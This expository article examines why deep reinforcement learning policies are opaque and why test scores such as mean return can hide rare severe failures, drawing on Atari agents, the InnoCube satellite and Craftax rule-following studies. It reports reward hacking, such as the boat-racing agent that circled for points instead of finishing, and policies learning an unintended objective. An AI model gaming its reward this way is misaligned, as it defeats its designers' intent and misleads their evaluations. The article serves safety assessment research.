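# The opacity of deep reinforcement learning policies and the difficulty of assessing them before deployment

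## How a deep reinforcement learning policy is trained and what it consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), a neural network chooses the actions. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, arranged in layers. DRL first became known for playing video games and Go, and engineers have since begun to use it to control robots, cooling systems and spacecraft. Training a controller this way makes it unusually hard to find out, before deployment, what it will do.

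### States, actions and rewards

The *agent* is the part of the system that makes decisions, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each step the environment is in some *state*, which is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number.

Often the agent has no access to the state, only to an *observation* of it. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on seven Atari console games. The program that imitates the console keeps an internal record of the game, but the agent received only the screen image, and quite different situations can produce the same image. For example, a still picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is travelling. The agent's input therefore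 consisted of the last four frames, which makes movement visible to the network, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains.

One run from a starting situation to an end, such as a single game, is an *episode*, and the total reward collected in it is the *return*. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. The aim of training is a policy with a high return on average. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets out the usual formal version, the expected discounted return:

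$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, τ is one possible history of states, actions and rewards under that policy, and r_t is the reward at step t. The sum runs until the episode ends, if it does. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward ten steps away is weighted at about 35 per cent. 𝔼 is the average over all the histories the policy could produce, which can differ because both the environment and the agent's choices may involve chance.

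A small example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, which the online demonstration *Gridworld* reproduces, illustrates the formula. An agent moves north, south, east or west on a five-by-five board. Most moves earn nothing, and walking into the wall loses 1 point. Squares A and B are both in the top row. Any move from A earns 10 points and takes the agent four squares down, while any move from B earns 5 and takes it two squares down. Circling through A therefore earns 10 points every five moves, and circling through B earns 5 every three. With γ = 0.9, circling through A forever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4, to an agent standing on A. Circling through B forever is worth about 18.5 to an agent standing on B. That agent can increase this to about 19.4 by collecting the 5 points once, then walking to A and circling through it from then on.

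The best policy for this board fits in a table of 25 rows, one for each square, with entries such as "one square east of A: go west". Anyone can read the table and know what the agent will do on every square.

### One round of learning

In the Atari experiments, the network received a screen and estimated the return that would follow each available action. There were between 4 and 18 actions, depending on the game. The agent acted at random for a set share of the time, so that it would also try actions with low estimates, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. The random share fell from 100 per cent to 10 per cent over the first million frames of training. The console program then carried out the chosen action and supplied the next screen and the change in score. The training program stored both screens, the action and the change in score as one experience.

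To update the weights, the training program drew 32 stored experiences at random from a memory of the latest million frames. For each, it compared the network's estimate with a better-informed one, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action on the next screen. Suppose the network rated "fire" at 2.0 on some screen, firing earned 1 point, and the best rating on the following screen was 2.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the new target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25. The program calculates which way to move each weight to bring the estimate closer to 3.25, and shifts all of them slightly. The agent is now somewhat more likely to fire on that screen. It may also be more likely to fire on many other screens, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. Mnih and colleagues ran this training for 10 million frames.

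A second family of algorithms does without the comparison of estimates and adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the result on which these algorithms rest, the policy-gradient identity, which one can write as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, π_θ(a_t | s_t) for the probability that the network gives to the action taken at step t, and G_t for the reward collected from that step onwards, discounted from the start of the episode. The gradient ∇ is a direction in which to move the weights. Each action that the agent took gets a push towards being likelier, and the size of the push depends on how much reward came afterwards.

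The expression does not include a description of how the environment works, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the weights and so drop out of the derivation. The method therefore needs only samples of what happened, which is a large practical advantage. It also means that training can succeed without anyone having written down why a given action is good.

The reward also does not show which action produced it. In some Atari games, the points for a move arrive thousands of steps later, and every action in between gets some of the credit. The training algorithm needs a great many episodes to distinguish the moves that mattered from those that happened around the same time.

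### From a table to a network

The first reinforcement learning systems stored their policies in large tables, according to *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 review by Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby. Tables were replaced because interesting problems have too many states. The Atari agent's input was four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, a complete table would need 2 to the power of 28,224 rows, a number about 8,500 digits long.

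A table could leave out most of those images, because they would never appear in a game. A worse problem is that it would hold nothing about screens the agent has not met, and in a complex game nearly every screen is new in some detail. A network can apply what it has learned from one screen to similar ones. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It played at least as well as a human expert would have in board positions that had never occurred in its training.

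Unlike a table, a deep network has no separate row for each situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes a later Atari network with three layers that scan the image for local patterns, then a layer of 512 units, then one output for each action. For a game with 18 actions, the network has about 1.7 million weights. No single weight corresponds to a situation or to an instruction such as "go west". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) counts deep networks as a notable cause of the opacity of recent AI models.

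Even a small DRL policy can be opaque. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that turns a small satellite, InnoCube, to point in a commanded direction. Its network takes 39 numbers as input, including the pointing error, the rate of spin and the speeds of three reaction wheels, motor-driven flywheels that turn the satellite as they speed up or slow down. The network has three layers of 64 units each and outputs three numbers, one torque for each wheel. It has about 11,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards but still far too many to read.

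The same satellite carries a conventional controller that follows a one-line formula. It applies one torque against the pointing error, in proportion to the error, and another against the spin, in proportion to the spin rate. A correction strengthens the second torque when the error is large. Engineers set the two main constants by hand. They can work out from the formula how the controller will respond if the satellite starts to spin twice as fast, but they can only find the network's response by running it on those inputs.

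### What the designers choose

People decide what a DRL policy observes, which actions it can take, what earns reward, and under what conditions it trains. The training program then finds the policy's behaviour based on those decisions.

The satellite's reward shows how indirect this control is. Djebko and colleagues wrote a formula that gives a large reward for pointing within about one degree of the target, a moderate one for getting closer, and a penalty for drifting away. When the operators later limited how fast the satellite could rotate, the team could not write that limit directly into the network. They instead added a penalty to the reward for spinning faster than 10 degrees per second and trained the network for another billion simulated steps. They also penalized abrupt changes of command, because they expected that the agent might otherwise avoid the spin penalty by jerking the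 wheels back and forth. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent collects reward in a way that the reward's designers did not want.

Choices made for convenience can also change what an agent is trained to do. Scores differ greatly from one Atari game to another, so Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in training as +1 and every loss as −1, which let them use the same settings for all seven games. They noted that this also left the agent unable to tell a large reward from a small one.

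Developers also shape a policy by choosing its training conditions. The team trained the satellite policy entirely in simulation and varied the simulated satellite from run to run, for example changing its resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent on each axis and its starting spin by up to 5 degrees per second. They did this to keep the network from depending on details that the simulation might have wrong, since neural networks tend to perform well within the range of cases they were trained on and badly outside it.

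But designers set only the range of conditions, and within that range the agent's actions determine which states it meets. An image classifier learns from a collection of photographs that somebody has assembled and can inspect, whereas a DRL agent generates its data as it trains, and the data shift whenever the policy does. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the best-rated action is to move left, most of the training data will come from the left-hand side of the screen, and if the best-rated action changes to moving right, most will come from the right. Their program draws at random from a memory of past experience, partly to dampen these swings. An agent may therefore get very little practice in states that its policy avoids, even though an accident or a push from outside could still put it there.

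### Policies in use, frozen or still learning

By 2021 Whittlestone and colleagues could point to a handful of practical uses of deep reinforcement learning (DRL), including notifications on Facebook, the cooling of Google's data centres and electronic trading at J.P. Morgan. More recent uses include two in space. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard motion control of Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot on the International Space Station, with a network trained in simulation. InnoCube, a satellite that nobody can reach to switch off, performed its first manoeuvre under a DRL policy on 30 October 2025 and settled to within one degree of its target on all three axes after 114 seconds. Both were demonstrations rather than routine service. Language models trained by reinforcement learning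 to carry out tasks are policies in the same sense, with text as both observation and action.

The InnoCube policy was *frozen*, meaning that the team finished training it on the ground, uploaded the weights and did not change them afterwards. In *continual learning*, the weights keep changing after release. The difference matters for safety assessment because test results for a frozen policy apply to the network that will later be used, whereas a policy that keeps learning may have changed within a month of being tested.

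Whittlestone and colleagues expected frozen agents to be confined to strictly regulated, static environments, and so assumed that most important applications would need some continual learning. The satellite's performance suggests that this was a little too pessimistic about frozen agents. Its wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after they came on, a delay the simulation had not included, but the frozen policy still brought the satellite to its target. Over six repetitions of one commanded turn on 17 December 2025, however, the time to settle ranged from 44 to 96 seconds. The policy's weights were identical each time, so the variation must have come from the satellite and its surroundings.

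Freezing a policy before deployment does not guarantee that it is safe. An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid it, which is unacceptable when it controls a car or a hospital's power supply. Training in simulation avoids this problem, but Whittlestone and colleagues warned that agents that do well in simulation may fail catastrophically outside it. Their central concern was verification. They wrote that it was widely accepted that "we currently lack adequate methods for verifying safety and reliability", even for systems frozen before deployment, and they judged the task harder still for systems that continue learning.

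An important safeguard on InnoCube is a module separate from the network. It compares the satellite's readings with fixed limits, and if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, the module switches the policy off and leaves the satellite to drift. Djebko and colleagues could rely on this because drifting does not harm InnoCube, whose solar panels cover all four long sides and generate power even while it tumbles. A car on a motorway cannot safely drift if its policy is switched off, so knowing in advance what the network will do matters much more.

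## What makes a policy opaque, and why that matters for safety assessment

A policy is *opaque* when people cannot tell from the policy itself what it will do or why. This depends partly on who the people are and what information they have. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that "opacity" can refer to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people who deal with it. The same network may be thoroughly opaque to a company that buys it and somewhat less opaque to the company that trained it.

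A common division of opacity into three causes comes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 work. A firm or government may conceal how a system works, its users may lack the training to understand it, or the mathematics may be so poorly suited to human reasoning that even experts cannot follow it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, treat this mismatch as the deepest level of opacity. Lack of training matters least for safety assessment, because an assessor can hire experts. Concealment and the mismatch matter more, and DRL adds two further sources of opacity because the policy's behaviour unfolds over many steps and nobody has written down the objective it has learned.

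### Weights that do not read as rules

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and weights in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three terms. Lipton was writing about models that learn from labelled examples and set reinforcement learning aside, but his terms apply reasonably well to policies.

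The network that turns the InnoCube satellite fails the first test because computing one set of wheel commands takes about 11,000 multiplications. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need around 15 hours to work out the commands for a single moment. The network also fails the second test, because its weights have no individual meanings. On the third test, Lipton wrote that deep learning comes with no advance guarantee that it will work on a new problem.

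Even someone who put in the 15 hours would not fully understand the policy, for reasons the philosopher Kathleen Creel explains in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. She distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a program carries out (*functional* transparency), knowing how the code carries it out (*structural* transparency) and knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data (*run* transparency). A machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the one it produces. Engineers usually know the learning algorithm in detail. They can also trace an input through a smaller network unit by unit, but may still not know how the learned algorithm arrives at its result or how much each unit contributed.

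Run transparency is also a separate matter. Reading the weights would not have revealed the delay in InnoCube's wheels, because the fault was not in the weights.

### Secrecy

Someone has *black-box access* to a policy when they can give it inputs and see its actions but cannot see its weights or its training. With *white-box access*, they can also inspect the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes.

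*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes the position of a buyer with black-box access to a policy. One example is the mobile phone network, where GS and colleagues expect DRL policies to adjust antenna tilt and transmission power. Operators often combine equipment from several vendors. To protect its intellectual property, a vendor may supply the policy as a sealed program, or as a remote service that receives a state and returns an action. The buyer then does not know what reward the vendor used, and the vendor may have trained the policy on easy targets and ignored a safety limit that matters to the buyer. The buyer also cannot use methods that need the network's internals, such as most mathematical proofs of safety, so *CORE-RL* instead runs many episodes and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate.

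Even a simple rule can be kept secret. If InnoCube's builders sold its conventional controller as a sealed program, the buyer could not read the constants in its formula. But a buyer who knew the form of the formula could work out the constants by testing a few well-chosen inputs, and would then understand the controller as well as its builders do. By contrast, disclosing the DRL policy in full would only put the buyer in the same position as the builders, who cannot interpret the weights either.

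An assessor with white-box access still has to ask separately for the reward formula and a record of the training conditions, because the weights contain neither.

### Behaviour spread over time

A policy's action changes what the policy observes next and so influences every later action in the episode, whereas a medical classifier's task ends with its diagnosis. Explaining each action separately does not explain the episode as a whole. Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning sorts the methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or a whole policy.

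In a toy example, a rule for keeping a car in the middle of its lane moves the car sideways to cancel the offset in the latest reading. If the readings are up to date, the car is in the middle after one step. If each reading arrives one step late, a car that has been 1 metre to the right moves to the middle, then to 1 metre left, stays there for a step, comes back through the middle to 1 metre right, and keeps weaving indefinitely. Each move has a complete and sensible explanation, such as that the car moved 1 metre left because the reading showed 1 metre right, but none of these explanations describes the weaving.

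This rule is short enough that someone could work out the weaving on paper, whereas they would have to run a network and watch it. Explaining why a network chose a single action doesn't help much either. The Atari agents chose "fire" when it had the highest estimated return, but that return depends on all the actions that come after, so explaining one action largely means forecasting the rest of the episode.

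Time also makes human oversight harder. Whittlestone and colleagues imagine a policy that manages a building's energy use and makes so many small decisions that nobody could practically review them, even afterwards. Even a reviewer who checked every decision individually could miss a fault like the weaving.

### An objective that nobody wrote down

Once a policy is frozen, the reward its designers wrote down no longer influences what it does. The policy is a set of weights that earned a high return under the training conditions, and those weights contain no explicit statement of an aim.

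Sometimes the problem is the reward itself. Whittlestone and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that was rewarded for scoring points, on the assumption that points would go with winning. The agent learned to score by driving in circles and knocking over targets, and it never finished the race. Someone with enough imagination could have foreseen this from the reward formula, because the agent did what the formula rewarded.

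A learned objective is harder to check, because a policy can learn to follow something else even when the reward is right. Suppose a network sees the five-by-five board from the previous section as a picture in which the 10-point square always carries the letter A and is always second from the left in the top row. "Go to the letter A" and "go to the second square in the top row" then earn the same return in every training episode. Only a board with the letter somewhere else would show which of them the network had learned. The network might even follow the letter on some boards and the position on others, in which case it would have no single objective to discover. Whittlestone and colleagues warned that people might not notice that a system was pursuing slightly the wrong objective until it was too late.

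### Opacity is different from size, chance and unpredictability

A policy can be too long for a person to read without being opaque. Suppose a policy is a table with a billion rows, each as readable as "obstacle within 5 metres, speed above 30: brake". At one row per second, a person would need about 32 years to read it. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a set of simple rules can be too large for anyone to calculate a decision in their head. But a programmer could have a computer list every row with a nearby obstacle and an action other than "brake", and the list would be complete. A network has no rows to search. In principle, one could build the table by running the network on every possible input, but for the Atari agents that table would be far too large to store.

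A decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, is a harder case. A tree that asks twelve questions in a row can have 4,096 different endings, so a reader who can follow one decision in a minute would need days to survey them all. Creel objects to treating an understanding of one path as a substitute for understanding the whole, because a program might have one path that anyone can follow, such as an input that immediately produces an error message, and be impenetrable everywhere else. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* accordingly limits the depth of its standard trees to keep them simulatable. Lipton suggests that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

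This is plausible for a person with pencil and paper, but less so for one with a computer, who can search the tree much as they would search the table. How readable the tree is also depends on what its questions are about. A person can read a branch as a rule if its questions are about speed and distance. If they are about whether pixel 12,408 is brighter than 90, the person can follow each step but learns little about why the policy chooses an action.

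A policy can be transparent even in a chaotic environment, where tiny differences grow quickly. If an error in a measured position doubles every second, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes about a metre after 20 seconds. Suppose a controller in such an environment follows the simple rule "push left whenever the pole leans left". Nobody could predict where the pole will be in half a minute, but an assessor can be certain that the controller will never push right while the pole leans left.

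Opacity is also different from randomness. A policy that tosses a fair coin is completely transparent, even though no one can predict any of the tosses. A frozen network with no random element always gives the same output for the same input, but it is still opaque. An opaque policy can also be fairly predictable. InnoCube's network settled the satellite on all six repetitions of one turn, so an operator could reasonably have expected it to succeed a seventh time without knowing how the network does it.

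Safety claims are usually about whole classes of situations, such as "it always brakes for an obstacle within 5 metres". People can check such a claim against a readable rule, but to test it on an opaque policy they have to run the policy on one situation after another.

### From opacity to the limits of testing

The reasoning that leads from opacity to doubts about testing has five steps:

1. Nobody can read from the policy what it will do in all the situations that matter.
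2. Assessors must therefore infer its safety from its behaviour.
3. Tests cover only a few of the situations that the policy will meet.
4. Policies that behave the same way in the tests can behave differently in use.
5. Good test results alone therefore do not establish that the policy is safe.

Premise 1 describes the current state of knowledge, and research could overturn it. Strong evidence against it would be people using a description of the network's workings to predict correctly, before running it, how it would act in new situations, and especially how it would fail. A plausible explanation given afterwards would be weak evidence. A readable copy of the policy would also weaken the premise if it matched the original closely enough, but Saulières reports that there is usually a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity.

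Premise 2 does not strictly follow from premise 1, because there are ways to learn about safety besides reading the policy and watching it. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range even if no one understands the weights. A separate safety device can also make safety depend less on the policy. For example, InnoCube's builders can rely on its cut-off module whatever the network has learned, as long as the module works.

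Premise 3 is not enough by itself. A pollster can question a thousand people and estimate the views of millions, as long as the thousand are a random sample of the right population. Testing becomes unreliable when the policy is used in kinds of situations that the tests did not sample, or when failures are so rare that a sample of ordinary size contains none. Evidence that the environment is small and closed would weaken the premise. On the five-by-five board, 25 tests cover everything. A factory arm that always picks up the same part from the same place is fairly close to that case, while a car in a city is very far from it.

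Premise 4 needs the most care because, as a matter of pure logic, it is true of everything. No finite number of safe crossings proves that a bridge will hold tomorrow, yet people sensibly keep using bridges. The argument therefore depends on the empirical question of whether DRL training produces policies that behave the same in tests but differently later, and does so often enough to worry about.

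Some indirect evidence comes from 2018 work by Henderson and colleagues, cited by Whittlestone and colleagues, which found that small changes to a network's design, or multiplying the reward by a constant, could change results significantly. The effect of the constant is surprising because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. These findings show that DRL training is sensitive to details that should not matter, but they do not show that the resulting policies would pass the same tests.

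Lipton's medical example bears more directly on premise 4. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct for the hospital records, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, patients with asthma would have received less of it and the prediction would have become false. Tests on past records could not have exposed this problem, because the prediction was correct for those records. The model only made predictions, but a DRL policy is, if anything, more exposed to this kind of failure, because its actions always affect the situations it meets next.

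Premise 4 would look weaker if a developer trained many policies with the same method and found that those with matching test results also performed alike in conditions well outside the tests. A long record of test results correctly predicting performance after deployment would weaken it too.

### Medicines and human drivers

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. Hatherley and colleagues take both examples from the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models, without assurance of some offsetting benefit, "simply a lethal prejudice". Examiners license human drivers even though people are opaque too. Lipton observes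 that people have none of his three forms of transparency, and that the process by which they explain a decision may differ from the one by which they made it.

Medical history gives this objection considerable support, because trials have often refuted plausible theories that doctors believed. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. Many people expected such vitamins to protect health, but the researchers stopped the trial early after those who took them developed more cancer than those who did not. A convincing account of how a network works could be just as wrong, so testing would remain essential even if premise 1 were false.

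Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison is a strong argument against banning opaque systems outright. They reply that an accurate diagnostic system does not necessarily make patients healthier, since the outcome depends on how doctors and patients respond to it. This applies only partly to a policy that controls a motor directly, because no doctor has to interpret its output. But a similar gap remains between what the tests measure and what happens in use, because much of the testing of DRL policies takes place in simulators, whereas patients in a drug trial receive the actual drug.

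The comparison with drugs defeats the idea that nobody should use what they cannot read, but it does not refute the five-step argument, which concludes only that test results *alone* are insufficient. Regulators never rely on trial results alone, because they also know a great deal about human bodies. Trial patients and later patients have the same organs and much the same chemistry, and doctors know many of the ways they differ, such as age and other illnesses. A drug's effects usually change gradually with the dose, so researchers can start low and watch for harm. After approval, doctors report side effects and regulators can withdraw the drug.

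A driving test relies on background knowledge even more heavily. It typically lasts less than an hour, and no examiner checks whether the candidate would recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume or wants to avoid a crash. The examiner can assume both because the candidate is a person who has lived among roads and pedestrians for years, and because there is a long record of how millions of earlier drivers drove after passing similar tests. Lipton suggests that handing control to a model may be reasonable if it tends to make mistakes only where humans also make them. If it fails on cases that people find easy, there may always be a reason to keep a person supervising.

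Much of this knowledge is missing for a trained policy. Lipton cites image classifiers that gave wrong answers after changes too small for a person to see, so an assessor cannot assume that a slightly different observation will lead to a similar action. Nor can the assessor assume that a policy that handles a hard situation will handle an easy one. How much is missing varies. InnoCube's builders, for example, understood the physics of a turning satellite and had a harmless state to fall back on.

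Policies are in some ways easier to test than drugs or drivers. Developers can copy a frozen network exactly, so the results of testing one copy apply to all of them, whereas no two drivers are the same. They can let the policy crash a million times in simulation without hurting anyone. They can also record every observation and action and, with white-box access, examine the network's internals in ways that are impossible with a driver's brain.

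However, every copy of a policy will make the same mistake when it receives the same observation, whereas human drivers have different weaknesses. A policy's good record is also not enough reason to trust a retrained version. Whittlestone and colleagues warn that seemingly innocent changes to a real-world training environment may greatly alter the resulting policy.

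## What a single performance figure records and what it hides

Developers usually sum up the tests of a DRL policy in one number, its *mean return*. They run the policy for N episodes and average the returns:

$$\hat{J}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G_i$$

Here G_i is the return from episode i. Testers often leave out the discount factor, even if training used one. The result estimates the quantity that training is meant to increase, so it is a sensible measure of whether training has worked.

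A single performance figure leaves out too much for a safety assessment. Two policies with the same mean return can differ in how much their results vary between episodes and in how often they break rules that the reward does not cover. The reward may also fail to match what the designers wanted. A published mean often combines results from several trained networks, although only one will be deployed.

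### Variation between episodes

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, used three algorithms to train networks on five Atari games. They trained ten networks for each combination of algorithm and game, and recorded 100 games by each network. On Q\*bert, the networks from one algorithm had a mean score of about 2,425, but their scores fell into two clusters, and very few games ended near that mean.

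On Breakout, another algorithm's networks averaged 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2, but their scores covered almost the whole range possible on the game's first level. The standard error describes how precisely the testers know the mean, not how much scores vary from game to game, and it shrinks as they add games, however erratic the agent is. If the figure pools all 1,000 games, a typical game was about 100 points away from the mean. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores, which only requires running a trained network for more games and takes much less computation than training new ones.

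A time limit on test episodes can hide the worst results before anyone calculates an average. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley, and it loses one point per step until it does. Early versions had no time limit, but a later one stops the episode after 200 steps. With that limit, a permanently stuck car scores −200, the same as one that would have escaped a moment later. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) ran one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made its mean score look better and its results look more consistent.

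### Violations and the worst episodes

Some requirements are easier to state as limits than as part of the reward. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated robot tasks that record a separate *cost* whenever the robot breaks a rule, for example by entering a hazardous area. In one example, an agent trained only for reward reached 33 goals in an episode by cutting straight through the hazards, while an agent trained with a limit on cost went around most of them and reached 31. Someone who saw only the rewards would choose the first agent without knowing that it had crossed the hazards.

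Reporting cost separately is a clear improvement, but the reported cost is usually a mean too. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. A policy with a cost of 20 in every episode would pass, and so would one with a cost of 320 in every sixteenth episode and none in the rest. Their formal definition is stricter and requires the expected cost to stay within the limit from every starting state. An average over many starting states cannot show whether a policy does badly from a few of them.

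Two imaginary policies, each tested over 100 episodes, illustrate the problem. Policy A commits one violation in each of 10 episodes, while Policy B commits all 10 of its violations in a single episode.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean violations per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean violations in the worst tenth of episodes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Episodes with a violation | 10% | 1% |
| Violations in the worst episode | 1 | 10 |

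The mean of the worst tenth of episodes, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is a *tail measure*, a statistic calculated from only the worst episodes. Here, a tester averages the number of violations in the ten worst episodes. Policy A has one violation in each of these episodes, while policy B has ten in one episode and none in the other nine, so the mean is one for both policies.

Using the worst hundredth of episodes would separate the policies, with values of 1 and 10. But that is a single episode, and testers need many more to estimate rare events with any confidence. Any other fraction would also fail to separate some pairs of policies. In this example, testers can avoid the problem by reporting the share of episodes with a violation and the worst count alongside the tail measure.

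Which policy is safer depends on what a violation does. If each violation scratches a warehouse shelf, the two policies do the same damage. If each is a wrong drug dose, and a patient can survive one but not ten in a row, policy B is much worse. If any violation shuts down a factory until an inspector visits, policy A causes ten shutdowns and policy B only one.

### Judging each episode before averaging

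These cases differ in what economists call a *utility function*, a rule u that assigns a value to an outcome. An evaluator can average the outcomes first and then apply u, or apply u to each episode and then average the results. If G stands for an episode's totals, such as its return and its number of violations, the two calculations are

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big].$$

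Suppose u is 1 for at most one violation and 0 for more. Both policies average 0.1 violations, so the utility of the average is 1 for both. The average of the utility is 1.00 for policy A and 0.99 for policy B, because one of B's episodes exceeds the limit. If u is instead 1 only when there are no violations, the utility of the average is 0 for both, while the average of the utility is 0.90 for A and 0.99 for B. Averaging before or after applying u gives the same result when u is linear, meaning that every violation subtracts the same amount.

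Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this difference in agents trained to play Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights in worlds that the program generates. They added three rules, each forbidding something that earns points. The first forbids killing harmless creatures such as cows, which are an easy source of food, although the agent can farm instead. The other two forbid harvesting more than eight units of wood in an episode and killing hostile creatures more than five squares away.

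They compared four training methods:

- A fixed penalty for each violation. In some versions, the episode also ended at the first violation or at the fourth.
- A weighted sum of the game's reward and the penalty, tried with five different weights.
- A *Lagrangian* method, which adjusts the penalty during training. The penalty rises when the average number of violations per episode is above a chosen budget and falls when it is below.
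- A utility calculated separately for each episode, so that good episodes cannot make up for a bad one.

For a budget of k violations per episode, the per-episode utility was

$$u=\sigma\big(12\,(k+0.5-v)\big)\,R-v,$$

where R is the episode's return from the game, v is the number of violations, and σ is a smooth switch that goes from 0 to 1. With a budget of one, an episode with a return of 35 is worth 35 if it has no violations, about 33.9 if it has one, and about −1.9 if it has two. The training program rewarded each step with the change in u that it caused, and these changes add up to the utility of the whole episode. The agent also received its running totals as input, because its best action depends on how much of the budget it has used.

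The study used 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three runs for every setting. Singh and colleagues then tested all the agents with the same detector, which counted violations but did not penalise them or end the episode. They ran about 2,400 test episodes for each setting. They counted each creature death because the game's own record registers each type of kill only once per episode, which would have made the worst agents look better.

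An agent trained without the rule against killing earned a mean return of 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of episodes. Avoiding nearly all killings cost every method between 5 and 6 points of return. When Singh and colleagues plotted mean return against mean violations, the four methods all lay on the same curve. They had expected this, because adjusting the weight on violations is enough to reach any point on that curve. They then compared three agents with similar mean returns:

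| Rule against killing | Per-episode utility | Lagrangian | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Violations per 1,000 steps | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Episodes with at least one violation | 56% | 48% | 76% |
| Episodes with more than one | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Mean violations in the worst tenth | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

The agent trained on the per-episode utility killed two creatures in 0.4 per cent of its episodes. These make up 4 per cent of its worst tenth, and the other episodes in that tenth had one killing each, so the mean for the tenth is 1.04. A weighted-sum agent given the same running totals as input did not achieve the same result, so the difference appears to come from the training objective and not from the extra information.

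The most striking contrast, between 1.04 and 2.20, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weighted-sum agent broke the rule nearly twice as often on average, and a mean count of violations would already have shown the problem. The agent's higher return is more of a handicap in the worst episodes, because higher returns on the shared curve come with more violations, although Singh and colleagues describe it as an advantage in the comparison.

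The Lagrangian agent is a much closer match to the per-episode agent, and the difference between them is modest. It had more than one violation in an episode about three times as often, but it had fewer episodes with any violation. The per-episode agent is preferable for someone who thinks a second killing is much worse than the first, and the Lagrangian agent for someone who wants as many episodes as possible without a killing. This trade-off isn't visible in their mean returns and mean violation rates, which are almost identical.

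The gap between these two methods was larger on the wood-harvesting rule, with worst-tenth means of 1.14 and 3.73 at about the same return. But Singh and colleagues consider that test weaker because the agents had little incentive to use their budget, and one training run collapsed. The test of the rule about hostile creatures provided almost no information because even the agent trained without the rule hardly ever broke it. The study is a preprint that covers one game and uses only three training runs per setting.

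Singh and colleagues limit their argument against the mean to cases where good behaviour in one episode cannot undo harm in another. Where violations do offset one another, as with a power or bandwidth budget, they consider the mean the right target and a simpler training method sufficient. For example, if a data centre uses too much electricity on Monday and correspondingly less on Tuesday, the average describes its consumption well.

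### High scores on a faulty reward

More detailed statistics do not help if the reward measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the experiment that produced the boat-racing agent mentioned earlier, which circled for points in the game CoastRunners and never finished the race. The game gives no points for progress around the course, but OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark for racing games.

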